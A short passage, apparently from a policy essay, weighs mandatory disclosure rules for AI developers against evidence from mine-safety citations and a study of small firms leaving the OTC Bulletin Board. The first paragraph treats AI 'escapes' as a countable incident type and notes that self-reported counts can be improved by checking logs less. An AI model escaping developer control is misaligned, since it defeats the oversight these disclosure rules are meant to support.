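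A developer that had to disclose its number of escapes in its annual report might similarly spend more on preventing them. But federal inspectors write the citations that mine owners disclose, whereas AI developers mostly count their own incidents, so a developer could also improve its published record by checking its logs less often. The mining result therefore supports disclosing outsiders' findings more than it supports disclosing companies' findings about themselves.

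Mandatory disclosure can also drive companies out of the markets that require it. American regulators required companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small stocks, to file regular reports. Bushee and Leuz (2005) found that the costs forced many of them off it. Most of these companies moved to a less regulated market, where investors learned less about them. An AI developer could avoid investor disclosure by staying private, but the state safety laws would still apply to it.
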